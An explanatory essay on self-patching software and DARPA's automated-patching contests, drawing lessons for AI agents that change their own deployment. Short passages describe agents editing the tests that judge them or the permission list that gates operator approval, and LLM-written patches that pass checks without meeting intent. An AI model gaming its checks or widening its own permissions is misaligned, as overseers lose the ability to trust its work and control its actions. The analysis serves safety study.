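# Lessons from self-patching software for AI that changes its own deployment

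## What is a self-patching system?

A self-patching system is software that finds faults in a program, or measures how well the program runs, and then changes the program's code or settings without a person approving each change. People build these systems mostly to save time. Tracking down one serious failure in a large computing system can take a team of programmers weeks, and the service may be down or vulnerable while they work.

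*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source runtime of the same name, a layer of software that starts other programs and keeps them running. In it, a language model writes small programs, called agents, that are meant to run for months alongside cameras, lamps and sensors. In a small recorded example, one agent watched a laptop camera and another counted the people who appeared. When the count reached ten, the counting agent tried to divide by zero and raised the same error three times in four seconds. The runtime sent the agent's code and the error message to a language model and replaced the old code with the rewritten version, and the count continued through 10, 11 and 12. Nobody had to read the new code before it ran.

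The user had deliberately asked for the division by zero to demonstrate the recovery, and the repaired counter no longer divides. "A repair restores liveness, not intent," Kasnesis and colleagues write. Losing the division did no harm here, but if the crash had come from code that mattered, such as a check on a sensor's range, a rewrite that dropped the check would have restored the service just as well.

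### Where the evidence comes from

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, launched two competitions to test machines that find and patch security flaws without human help. The entrants were cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find a flaw, prove it with an input that (for example) crashes the target, and patch it. *ATLANTIS* (2025), one finalist team's account of its own system, describes the 2016 contest as using simplified programs in a controlled testbed. The 2025 contest used real open-source projects written in C and Java. It defined a patch as a fix that resolves the flaw while preserving functionality, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

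Automated program repair is an academic field with a longer record of experiments. It usually starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three phases: locating suspicious code, generating candidate patches, and running the tests on each candidate to reject those that fail. Early tools searched through mechanical variations of the program. Newer ones use a language model to generate candidates, which widens the range of both possible fixes and wrong patches that look right.

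Self-adaptive software often changes its settings rather than its code. A common example is a cloud service that adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce the field to practitioners. Such a system is built around a feedback loop, in which it repeatedly measures itself, decides on a change and applies it. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, can help show whether the changes ever settle. Research grew rapidly after IBM set out its programme for "autonomic computing" in the early 2000s, according to the literature review *Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wong, Wagner and Treude, 2021).

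### The cycle: monitor, analyse, plan, execute

The standard description of the feedback loop comes from that IBM programme. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a manager program that monitors a resource, analyses its measurements, plans a change and executes it. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge about the system, and engineers now abbreviate the loop as MAPE-K.

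Kephart and Chess give the example of an upgrade to an accounting system. Minutes after five new modules are installed, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them. The system reverts to its old version, then uses log files and a map of module dependencies to infer which module is at fault. It sends a ticket to a developer, who debugs the module. Kephart and Chess expected self-healing systems to install known patches, and to alert a programmer to write a new one where none existed.

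ClearView, a system that Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009) present in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, closed that gap for a narrow class of faults. It patched the Firefox web browser while the browser was running, without access to its source code. Its parts fit the MAPE-K cycle closely:

- Knowledge: during normal use ClearView records invariants, conditions that held every time the program reached a given instruction, such as "this value is never below zero".
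- Monitoring: detectors watch for two kinds of failure, writes outside the memory a program has reserved and illegal jumps to other code. On a failure they stop the program and report the location.
- Analysis: ClearView checks which invariants near that location break in failing runs and hold in normal ones.
- Planning: for each such invariant it generates patches that force the condition to be true again. If a value $v$ should never fall below $c$ and does, one patch simply sets $v = c$.
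- Execution: it applies the highest-ranked patch and goes on watching.

A patch counts as a tentative success once the program has run for ten seconds without failing or crashing. ClearView ranks patches by the score $(s - f) + b$, where $s$ is the number of successes, $f$ the number of failures and $b$ a bonus that a patch keeps until its first failure. A patch that fails later loses points, and a better-scoring candidate can replace it. The scheme is sensible, but the invariants record what the program used to do, which is usually close to what its makers wanted but is not the same thing. The score measures whether the program keeps running without failing or crashing. In Wactorz, too, a repaired agent counted as recovered once it ran without errors.

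People take part in the MAPE-K cycle by setting its goals. Kephart and Chess thought this would reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the consequences of any mistake in the goals. Some newer designs also give people a role inside the loop. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) sets out eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. At the approval stage, a written policy determines whether a human must confirm the change. If the policy never requires confirmation, the loop runs unattended, as ClearView's does.

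### The software that changes and the software that changes it

Engineers divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work users care about, while the managing system contains the feedback loop and makes the changes. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) explains the split as a way to control complexity, since engineers can maintain each part separately. In the Wactorz recording, the counting agent was the managed system, and the runtime, together with the language model it called, was the managing system.

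The split also matters for safety, because a bad change to the managed system leaves the managing system intact and able to reverse the change. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) builds on this split. It describes a program that maintains a sibling agent but does none of that agent's tasks. The program may rewrite one section of the agent's prompt (the standing instructions that a language model receives) but not the section that defines the agent's core identity. It may only propose changes to code.

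Kephart and Chess predicted in 2003 that the distinction between manager and managed element might become merely conceptual, or "may melt away". An AI agent that can write to the files it runs from is a plausible example of what they had in mind.

### What a passing test establishes

Each of these systems needs a check, meaning any automatic test or measurement that decides whether a change goes through. For code, the check is usually a test suite, which is a set of inputs, each with an expected outcome. A pass shows that the patched program produced those outcomes on those inputs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, say that whether the program does what it should also depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether the expected outcomes are right, and the environment in which the tests run. A program can even pass without producing the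 expected output. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, describe acceptance tests that checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, so any program that returned zero passed regardless of its output.

A reproduction test fails on the faulty program and passes once the fault is gone, while regression tests cover behaviour that the repair should leave alone. A patch can pass the reproduction test and still break something that no regression test covers. Passing tests whose results guided the search for a patch is weaker evidence than passing tests that the evaluators held back until the search was over.

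Five lines of Python are enough to show the problem:

```python
def average(readings):
    total = 0
    for r in readings:
        total += r
    return total / len(readings)
```

The function crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. Suppose a thermostat uses it, and the designers want `None` (Python's marker for "no value") when the sensor has sent nothing. Suppose also that the test suite has only two tests, one checking that the average of 4 and 6 is 5 and the other that an empty list doesn't cause a crash. Here are three candidate replacements for the last line, with the result each gives on three inputs.

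| New last line | `[4, 6]` | `[]` | `[10, 20]` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return 5` | 5 | 5 | 5 | plausible, overfitting |
| `return total / max(len(readings), 1)` | 5 | 0 | 15 | plausible, overfitting |
| `return total / len(readings) if readings else None` | 5 | `None` | 15 | plausible, correct |

All three patches are plausible, meaning that they pass every available check. A correct patch removes the underlying fault and keeps the program's intended behaviour. An overfitting patch is plausible but incorrect, because it fits the checks and not the intention behind them. Any reviewer would catch `return 5`. The version with `max` is more worrying because it looks like ordinary defensive programming, but it makes the thermostat treat a silent sensor as a room at zero degrees. One extra test would expose the mistake, but only someone who knew that the designers wanted `None` could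 write that test.

Researchers define a "correct" patch in different ways. *ComPass* counts a plausible patch as correct if it is semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix. Wu and colleagues point out that a developer's code also contains incidental choices, so a patch can behave differently and still meet the requirement. For a live service, it is more useful to define correctness by intended behaviour, since there is usually no developer's fix to compare with during a repair. This definition is also harder to apply, because somebody has to know what behaviour was intended.

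By these definitions, the repaired counter in Wactorz was an overfitting patch. Wactorz screens generated code for forbidden operations, such as deleting files, before the code runs, and then watches for runtime errors. Neither check compares the code with the user's request, so the repaired counter could pass both and still omit the division the user had asked for. A more faithful repair would have attempted the division, caught the error and continued counting. The survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists such patches, which suppress a symptom without meeting the specification, as a persistent risk of repair by language models.

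### What an AI agent can change

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, and its deployment includes a good deal besides code. Self-modification is a change that the agent makes to any of the following:

- Its code. Wactorz saves a repaired agent's source, so the rewrite outlives a restart.
- Its settings, such as which version of a trained model is in service. Wactorz can retrain a model on recent sensor readings and promote the new version, with no person involved unless the promotion policy requires one.
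- Its instructions and memory. VIGIL edits part of a prompt; agents in Wactorz store data that they read back after a crash.
- Its permissions. Wactorz holds back any software package that is not on an approved list until the operator agrees to it. An agent able to edit the list could skip that step.
- Its tools, meaning the packages, connections and other programs it can call on.
- The tests that judge it. Coding agents already write tests of their own and revise their code after seeing the results.

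Edits to permissions and tests need separate treatment because they change which later edits the system can accept. Unlike a bad line of code, which is one fault, a weakened test lets through an unknown number of faults.

### How far the comparison reaches

AI agents that change their own deployment have much in common with self-patching software. They go through the same cycle, rely on a finite set of checks that stand in for what people want, and face the same pressure to act before a person can look.

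The comparison is weakest on the word "self", because most systems in the record repaired some other program. The competition entrants worked on software supplied by the organisers, who also did the scoring, and ClearView patched Firefox. The multi-agent system in *SelfHeal* (2026) fixes bugs in other AI agents, one file at a time. Even in Wactorz, the program that failed was not the one that organised the repair. We can therefore learn a good deal from this record about bad patches to a managed system, but much less about damage to the system that manages it.

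The kinds of fault also differ. A detector can catch a crash or an illegal memory write at a known location, but a badly worded instruction or a false entry in an agent's memory may make the agent's work somewhat worse without producing an error. An agent can also make a far wider range of changes, because it can write whatever code or text its permissions allow. A conventional self-adaptive system often selects from configurations that its designers foresaw, and ClearView had a handful of patch templates.

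A program under repair has helped to grade itself at least once, by accident. Wu and colleagues recount that early repair experiments included the interpreter for the programming language PHP, and that the set-up let the patched interpreter take part in judging its own tests. An agent that can edit its tests has that kind of influence over every check it faces.

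## What happened when machines patched live services unaided?

On 4 August 2016, in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, seven cyber reasoning systems spent more than eight hours attacking one another's software and patching their own. An air gap prevented the people who had built the systems from intervening. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) compares the day to waiting outside an operating room. The final is an unusually good test of unattended patching because DARPA scored every service in every round and published the data.

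Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won first place and $2 million (DARPA, 2016). Xandra came second and won $1 million. Mechanical Phish, built by the Shellphish team at the University of California at Santa Barbara, came third and won $750,000. Mike Walker, the programme's manager, said that the machines patched many flaws within minutes "without damaging software or availability" (Nextgov, *Highlights from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016). Many patches did work that well, but five of the seven systems, including Mechanical Phish, finished with fewer points than an entrant would probably have earned by doing nothing.

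### The game and its score

The organisers prepared 82 small network services for the final, each with at least one security flaw, and gave every team its own running copies. The final had about 95 rounds of at least five minutes each, and each service stayed in play for at least ten rounds. In any round, a system could attack an opponent's copy, submit a replacement for one of its own, or both. An attack counted only if it proved the vulnerability by crashing the program in a way the attacker controlled or by reading four bytes of secret data.

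Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who helped to run the contest, set out the scoring in *House Rules*. For each service in each round, a team earned

$$\text{points} = 100 \times A \times S \times E$$

- $A$ is availability, from 0 to 1. It is the lower of two marks, one for function (how many of the organisers' tests the program still passes) and one for performance (how much extra memory, time and file size it uses). The first 5% of extra memory or time cost nothing.
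- $S$ is security. It is 2 if no opponent broke into the service that round and 1 if anybody did.
- $E$ is evaluation, the contest's word for success in attack. It rises from 1 to 2 with the number of opponents hit, so an attack that works on two of the six gives 1.33.

The organisers multiplied the terms so that a program that does nothing, which is perfectly secure but has $A$ at zero, would earn nothing. They also wanted a check that needed no human judge, so each service's author had to supply a generator that produced thousands of test cases, each with the logic to decide whether the answer was right.

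The qualifying round in June 2015 had scored systems with the same product but measured security differently, which turned out to matter a great deal. Each system had 24 hours to patch 131 programs, and the organisers then ran their own reference attacks against the programs it returned. A program got a security mark of zero if it came back unpatched or if its patch blocked none of the attacks. The organisers dropped the reference attacks for the final because they thought these would probably stop working once teams began to change their programs. The security mark then depended only on whether opponents' attacks succeeded.

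| Strategy for one service | Qualifying round | Final, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Patch perfectly and prove the flaw | 4 | up to 4 |
| Patch perfectly, never attack | 2 | 2 |
| Attack, never patch | 0 | up to 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 if no opponent breaks in, 1 if one does |

(The figures leave out the factor of 100.)

Installing a patch also took the service offline for a round, during which it scored zero. Price and colleagues explain that downtime is expensive in real life and that the organisers wanted to discourage teams from repeatedly replacing programs. The pause also let opponents download the new version and look for holes in it. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced. This is limited evidence that the patches were safe, because opponents may not have looked closely. Team Shellphish (2017) wrote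 in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that opponents' patched programs were too dangerous to analyse in depth, since they could contain code that crashed or clogged the analysis tools. The team knew of nobody who had tried such an analysis.

### When a patch was worth a round of downtime

Suppose a service has $n$ rounds left, and in each round there is a chance $q$ that at least one opponent breaks into the unpatched program. Suppose also that the team has no working attack of its own on this service, so $E = 1$. If the team doesn't patch the service, it earns 2 in a round without a break-in and 1 in a round with one (again in hundreds of points). That averages $2 - q$ per round, or $(2-q)n$ over all $n$ rounds.

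A patched service earns nothing in the first round. If the patch then stops every attack and leaves availability at $a$, each of the remaining $n - 1$ rounds earns $2a$. Patching therefore pays when

$$2a(n-1) > (2-q)n$$

With ten rounds left and a flawless patch ($a = 1$), this means $q$ must be above 0.2. If the patch reduces availability by just 5%, the threshold rises to 0.29. With twenty rounds left, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and about 0.2, because there are more good rounds to make up for the lost one. With two rounds left, even a flawless patch against an attack that is certain to happen only breaks even.

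Chris Eagle (2017), one of the organisers, wrote that competitors had proved flaws in 20 of the 82 services. In at least five of those, they found flaws that nobody had planted. The published data cover 1,422 service-rounds, each being one service in play for one round. An attack succeeded against at least one team in 259 of them, or 18%.

That average is close to break-even, but hardly any service was near it. For 62 services, $q$ was zero as far as anybody demonstrated, and every patch was a loss. For the other 20, $q$ was high. If they stayed in play for an average length of time, attacks succeeded in about three rounds out of four, and a decent patch would quickly have gained more than it lost. It was hard to tell the two groups apart while the game was running.

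A system could see when its own programs crashed and could record most of the traffic they received, but neither reliably indicated a break-in. Team Shellphish report that crashes did not necessarily correspond to successful attacks, and that the programs' complicated behavior made it difficult to replay recorded traffic to check for one. Price and colleagues still think that a system should ideally have patched only after detecting a successful attack.

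### Shellphish patched nearly everything

Before the final, Shellphish considered four policies: never patch, patch on detecting an attack, patch after launching an attack of its own, or always patch. A few hours before the start, it chose to always patch. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues attribute this partly to the team's confidence that its patches were effective and added little overhead. The team also expected opponents to break into about 70% of the programs in the final, because systems had crashed about that share in the qualifying round, but the actual figure was 24%.

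Mechanical Phish could patch a service without knowing what was wrong with it. It applied generic protections to every program, such as encrypting the addresses that tell a function where to return. These were quick and made many attacks fail, but they didn't count as correct patches because they left the underlying fault in place. Mechanical Phish installed its best available patch in the second round of a service's life, or one round later if it had an attack ready, so that the attack could run first. It then watched the availability scores. If they fell below a threshold, it restored the original program (a rollback) and never patched that service again.

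Shellphish had tested this machinery on programs from the qualifying round, compiled in many different ways. Fewer than 2% of the patches broke a program or pushed its performance below 85%, the level at which the team planned to withdraw a patch. Because of that result, and because its own measurements of speed and memory were so unreliable, the team stopped testing each patch's function and performance before installing it.

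In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, 10 because the patch broke the program and 7 because it hurt performance too much. That is 22%, more than ten times the forecast. The availability scores were also noisy, and at one point a false reading led Mechanical Phish to withdraw all its patches at once. It lost more points to a race condition. The part of the system that submitted patches and the part that tracked the state of the game could be on different rounds, so Mechanical Phish sometimes submitted several patches for one service in successive rounds, each with its own downtime. It made 107 submissions, one fewer than the team that made the most. Team Shellphish estimated that the downtime rounds alone lost Mechanical Phish around 17,000 points.

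According to the published scores, Mechanical Phish earned 850 points in round 2, as its first batch of patches went in. An entrant that had changed nothing would have earned 2,600.

A breakage rate like that also raises the chance of attack at which patching breaks even. Suppose 22% of patches are bad, and each bad one uses up three rounds: one to install it, one at zero availability while the system detects the fault, and one to restore the old program. With ten rounds left and otherwise perfect patches, the break-even chance rises from 0.2 to about 0.34. This figure is rough, since a patch that is merely slow still earns something. A team that expected 2% breakage and attacks on 70% of services had good reason to patch, but it had underestimated breakage and overestimated attacks, and both errors favoured patching.

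Other teams misjudged their own patches too. The security company Trail of Bits entered the qualifying round with a system that patched 94 programs. Of these, 56 kept all their functions, 30 lost some and 8 stopped working, according to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015). DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret to prevent teams from tuning their systems to them, so the company built its own. By the company's measurements, its system scored 106, enough for second place. The official score was 21.36, which put it ninth and out of the final. The company had worked hard to save memory even though this used more processor time, but processor time was the bigger problem in the official measurements.

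In the final, one team, which Price and colleagues do not name, generally patched a service only when it appeared to be compromised, which was the sensible policy. But its system left patches in place even when feedback showed that the patched services had zero availability. The team later explained in an interview that at the last minute it had removed the code that responded to poor availability.

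### What an idle entrant would have scored

Shellphish used the published data to calculate what it would have scored under other policies. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017) made a similar calculation with a game-theory model in *How Shall We Play a Game?*. They used the first 15 rounds to estimate how good each side was at finding flaws, then used the model to select Shellphish's moves. The model initially assumed that patches lost no points, and this assumption was later updated to match the observed losses. The table lists these hypothetical results in italics alongside the real ones.

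| Entrant | Points |
|---|---|
| *Shellphish, patching only after launching its own attack* | 271,506 |
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| *Shellphish, following the game-theory model* | 268,543 |
| *Shellphish, never patching* | 267,065 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| *Idle entrant, independent estimate* | 258,500 |
| *Idle entrant, Shellphish's estimate* | 255,678 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish's actual result) | 254,452 |
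| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

Shellphish would have won if its system, Mechanical Phish, had patched a service only after finding its own way to attack it. If one system can break into a service, the others probably can too. This policy requires no detector and no forecast of the overall attack rate. Mechanical Phish broke into 15 services, more than any other system, so its own attacks were a fairly good guide to which 20 services were in danger.

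If Shellphish had attacked but never patched, it would have finished second, with 11,387 points more than if it had done nothing. Its patches lost it a net 12,613 points, so the most successful attacker in the contest finished 1,226 points below the score it would have had by doing nothing.

The patches did stop attacks. Opponents broke into 12 of Shellphish's services, the fewest for any team, and succeeded in 68 service-rounds, compared with the 259 that a team that did nothing might have suffered. At about 100 points each, the attacks it avoided were worth roughly 19,000 points. Shellphish lost nearly as many points to downtime, and further points to slow and broken patches.

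Both estimates put an idle entrant in third place, but they rest on different assumptions. Shellphish's estimate counts a service as broken in every round after the first successful attack on any team. The independent estimate, based on DARPA's raw round-by-round data, counts it as broken only in rounds when an attack on some team succeeded. It also assumes that the entrant would have had perfect availability throughout and that the organisers scored each round correctly.

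Both could overstate how well an idle entrant would have done, because the data may undercount the attacks that would have worked on unpatched programs. An attack that failed against six patched copies was not recorded as a success, but it might have worked on an unpatched seventh. Teams might also have held attacks back once they saw that everyone had patched. Team Shellphish doubt that this happened often, because Mayhem patched only 10 programs and so nearly always offered an unpatched target. Running every recorded attack against the original programs would settle the question.

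The scores were also noisy. In the first round of a service's life no team could yet have patched it, so all seven should have had the same availability. But Shellphish averaged 0.9824 and the luckiest team 0.9985. Team Shellphish calculate that swapping the two teams' luck would make a difference of 3.2% in total score, more than the gap between second and third place. The half a per cent by which the idle entrant beat Mechanical Phish is therefore too small to mean much. The 12,613 points between patching everything and patching nothing are about 5% of the score and harder to attribute to luck.

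Shoshitaishvili and colleagues add that every team could find a better strategy in hindsight, and that nobody knew beforehand how many services would be compromised. That excuses the choice, but it doesn't change what the teams lost by patching.

### How Mayhem won after it went silent

Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reports that Mayhem led for most of the contest but crashed more than halfway through. Its last successful attack came in round 49, and it was offline for most of the second half. Its services kept running in the versions it had last installed, and they kept earning points.

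After round 49, Mayhem was 11,814 points ahead of the independent do-nothing estimate. It had stopped working, but over the remaining 46 rounds its lead shrank by just 272 points, to 11,542. Mechanical Phish, which was still attacking and patching, fell 2,392 points behind the same estimate over those rounds, so Mayhem outscored it by about 2,100 points.

Mayhem built its lead in the first thirty rounds, through attack. By round 49 it had broken into 10 services, compared with 6 for Mechanical Phish. But it also applied patches selectively. Brumley (2018), ForAllSecure's chief executive, describes the procedure in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. When Mayhem received a program, it generated regression tests and built several patched versions, some with general hardening and others with a fix for a particular flaw. It then ran the tests on each version to measure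 how much function and speed had been lost. If a patch added 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless there was reason to think that somebody was attacking.

This left Mayhem's services fairly exposed. Opponents broke into 16 of them, in 160 service-rounds, more than twice Mechanical Phish's total. Mayhem still won, because a successful attack halved a service's points for the round, while patching the service reduced them to zero.

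Xandra, the only other system to beat the baseline, was much better defended. It ranked first in security, second in availability and only fourth in proving flaws, according to its makers' account, *Xandra*. Team Shellphish suspect that it could detect attacks and patched only when it was under attack.

### Few attacks and strict rules

A defender of automatic patching can fairly blame the contest, and Price and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that patching in advance may be the best strategy where opponents can break most services, but that the final wasn't that kind of environment. Had the organisers kept the reference attacks, teams would have had more reason to defend and more chance to show what their patches could do. The systems could block some serious flaws. When the organisers included the flaw that the SQL Slammer worm had exploited, six of the seven systems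 patched it.

The availability rules also penalized such small programs heavily. Some services used so little memory that one extra page could push the availability score to zero. A few teams reduced the penalty with tricks that exploited the scoring, but a patch with too much overhead for the final might go unnoticed on an ordinary server. Some real services can also be updated without going offline. If no round is lost to the update, patching is worthwhile whenever $q$ exceeds $2(1-a)$, which is 0.1 for a patch that lowers availability by 5% and zero for one that doesn't lower it at all.

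The price of a break-in matters even more. Let $k$ be the cost of one successful attack, measured in rounds of normal service. Patching then pays when

$$q > \frac{n - a(n-1)}{kn}$$

In the contest $k$ was one half, which gives the threshold of 0.2 for a perfect patch with ten rounds left. If a break-in did as much harm as ten rounds of lost service, $k$ would be ten and the threshold would be 0.01. Even with Shellphish's breakage rate, the threshold would stay below 0.02, far under the 18% of service-rounds in which attacks succeeded, so Shellphish's policy of patching everything would have comfortably beaten doing nothing. A $k$ of one half may be about right for a public weather page, but even ten may be too low for a hospital's patient records.

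So the idle entrant's third place is weak evidence about whether automatic patching is worthwhile elsewhere. Shellphish's breakage figures are harder to attribute to the contest's conditions. Lenient performance rules might have saved the 7 patches that it withdrew for poor performance, but it withdrew the other 10 because the programs were broken, and a higher attack rate would not have fixed those. The contest also made patching easier in several ways. Its programs ran on a purpose-built operating system with seven system calls, whereas Linux has more than 300, and each round the organisers told every team how well its patched programs were working. The services also had no file storage, so once Mechanical Phish had restored an old program, there was no corrupted data to clean up.

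## Did patches improve when language models wrote them?

In 2016, Mechanical Phish could protect a program without knowing what was wrong with it. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), required systems to repair the flaws themselves, and by then language models could write the patches. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems had about 143 hours to work on real open-source software without human help. The systems produced working patches for most of the planted flaws. But experts who read the patches found that many were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check, and several systems broke down long before the end.

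### Real software and a forgiving score

The organisers built 48 scored tasks from 24 projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The smallest had 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. In 32 tasks the system had to look for flaws in a recent change to the code, while in the other 16 the flaws could be anywhere in the project. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the fix from its training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *ATLANTIS*, the systems could use the internet only to reach approved models and whatever they needed to build themselves.

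Systems could earn up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability and up to 6 for a patch, a weighting DARPA (2025) had announced before the final. They could earn up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a bug report was real or a false alarm. They could also earn up to 7 points for a bundle linking the proof, patch and report for the same flaw, but they lost points if a link was wrong. The value of proofs, patches and verdicts on bug reports fell steadily over the 6 or 12 hours of a task, reaching half at the deadline.

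The organisers then multiplied a team's total for each task by

$$1 - (1-r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the loss is negligible. At 50% it is about 6%, and at 40% about 13%.

These rules favor guessing. Suppose, ignoring bundles, that a system has immediately proved and patched one flaw, for 8 points, and then guesses at a second patch. A right guess adds up to 6 points. A wrong guess lowers $r$ to two thirds and loses 0.1 points, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above about 1.6%. The penalty is large only after many wrong guesses, and ten would take away nearly half of the 8 points.

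A patch that failed the project's functionality tests earned nothing, but it didn't lower $r$ either, because the organisers accepted that a system might not have all the tests. In 2016 a patch like that could reduce a service's score to zero for as long as it stayed installed. Nobody installed the 2025 patches on a running service, so they couldn't cause an outage. The final therefore measured how well machines write patches, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they apply them.

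The scoring was strict in one respect, because the organisers tested each patch against their own proofs of the flaw and every proof that any team had submitted. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found would fail if a rival had triggered the same flaw with a different input. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* describes how the company's system tested its proofs against existing patches and submitted some because they might break other teams' patches. Few software projects have their patches tested by opponents who gain from breaking them.

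### From a crash to a patch

The seven systems differed a great deal in design, but their patching followed much the same steps:

1. Root-cause analysis. A program often crashes some distance from the mistake that caused the crash. Four systems had a separate component to trace the mistake, and three of these compared several crashing inputs to do so. The others left the diagnosis to the model that wrote the patch.
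2. Generation. A language model reads the crash report, searches the project for relevant code and writes a change. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, ran eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one of them produced a patch that passed its checks.
3. Validation. The system compiles the patched program, replays the crashing input and runs the project's own tests, though one system skipped the tests. After a failure, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt. Three systems also asked a language model to judge some or all of the patches. Two used fuzzing, which means running the program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it.
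4. Removal of duplicates. One mistake can produce hundreds of crashing inputs. Four systems looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped every crash they knew of.
5. Submission. An early patch earned more, but a later one could be tested against more crashes. Most systems submitted quickly. Shellphish's waited at least an hour.

Three systems also patched suspected flaws without proving them. The company Theori allowed its system up to two of these speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof, according to Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta built the same ability but switched it off before the final to protect its accuracy.

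### What DARPA counted

The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, which used different tasks, the entrants found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15, taking about two hours per patch. These totals pool all the teams, so a flaw counts as patched if any of the seven systems fixed it.

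Published percentages differ because DARPA first miscounted the planted flaws. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave 70 as the total, which made the shares 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises them to 86% and 68%. (The corrected announcement also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified. It is a share of all 63. Of the 54 they identified, the teams patched 80%.)

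The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA reported 18 of these (6 in C and 12 in Java) and 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later worked through the full contest database and list 25 in ten projects (10 in C and 15 in Java), with 12 patched. The counts probably differ because of timing, since according to Carney's slides, more information would follow once the project maintainers had been told.

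Carney's slides define DARPA's figure of $152 per task as the cost of any success, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle, so it is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, and Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures imply 99 accurate patches. That comes to about $3,600 per accurate patch, including the cost of finding the flaws and everything else the systems did.

### Accurate patches and wrong ones

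| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% |

About half of the 202 patches were accurate, and two teams, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, submitted 89 of the 103 inaccurate ones. Zhang and colleagues found that these came mostly in bursts on one or two tasks, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Under the rules, a working patch could count as inaccurate if another patch already covered the same flaw, so a low accuracy rate doesn't necessarily mean bad code. High rates can also mislead, because Shellphish's 100% is based on only 11 patches and every team's figures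 leave out patches that failed the functionality tests.

Although the penalty was mild, Theori lost 16.3 points to it, enough to drop from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits. That drop cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on the 63 planted flaws to learn how often a patch can pass its checks and still be wrong. They used two simpler agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal search-and-patch program taken from Team Atlanta's system. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from February 2025. For each flaw, the agents received a proof of vulnerability and a crash report, and had three runs with up to three patches in each. Two security experts then checked the patches that had compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functionality tests.

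Claude Code produced 53 such patches, and the experts judged 20 of them wrong (37.7%). For MultiRetrieval it was 26 of 57 (45.6%). All 46 were overfitting patches, and they went wrong in several ways:

- Wrong root cause. Some flaws made PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, loop forever on a malicious document. Agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the faulty loop as it was.
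- Incomplete fix. Another PDFBox flaw let a malicious document make the program fetch outside files. An agent tightened the settings of the component responsible but left out a critical one.
- Altered behaviour. A library for unpacking archives had a flaw that let files escape the destination folder. One patch rewrote the links inside the archive from relative to absolute paths, when it should only have checked where they led.
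- New bug. In shadowsocks, a networking tool, a patch added a stray `break` statement, and part of the code that encodes text could no longer run.
- Missing domain knowledge. A network packet states its own length, and an attacker can make that statement false. Some Wireshark patches trusted the stated length where they needed one that the program had verified.

The archive patch stops the attack and the archive still unpacks, but the links now point to fixed locations. The patch could survive for years because nobody would notice the problem until somebody moved the folder.

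The contest systems did better than the two simple agents, correctly fixing 16 flaws that both had failed to fix. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several proofs, fuzz the patched program or have a language model review its own work. Zhang and colleagues put the share of wrong patches at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. These figures come from the contest's scoring, which treats duplicates and broken functions differently from an expert reading the code, so comparing them with the 38% to 46% for the simple agents gives only a rough measure of improvement.

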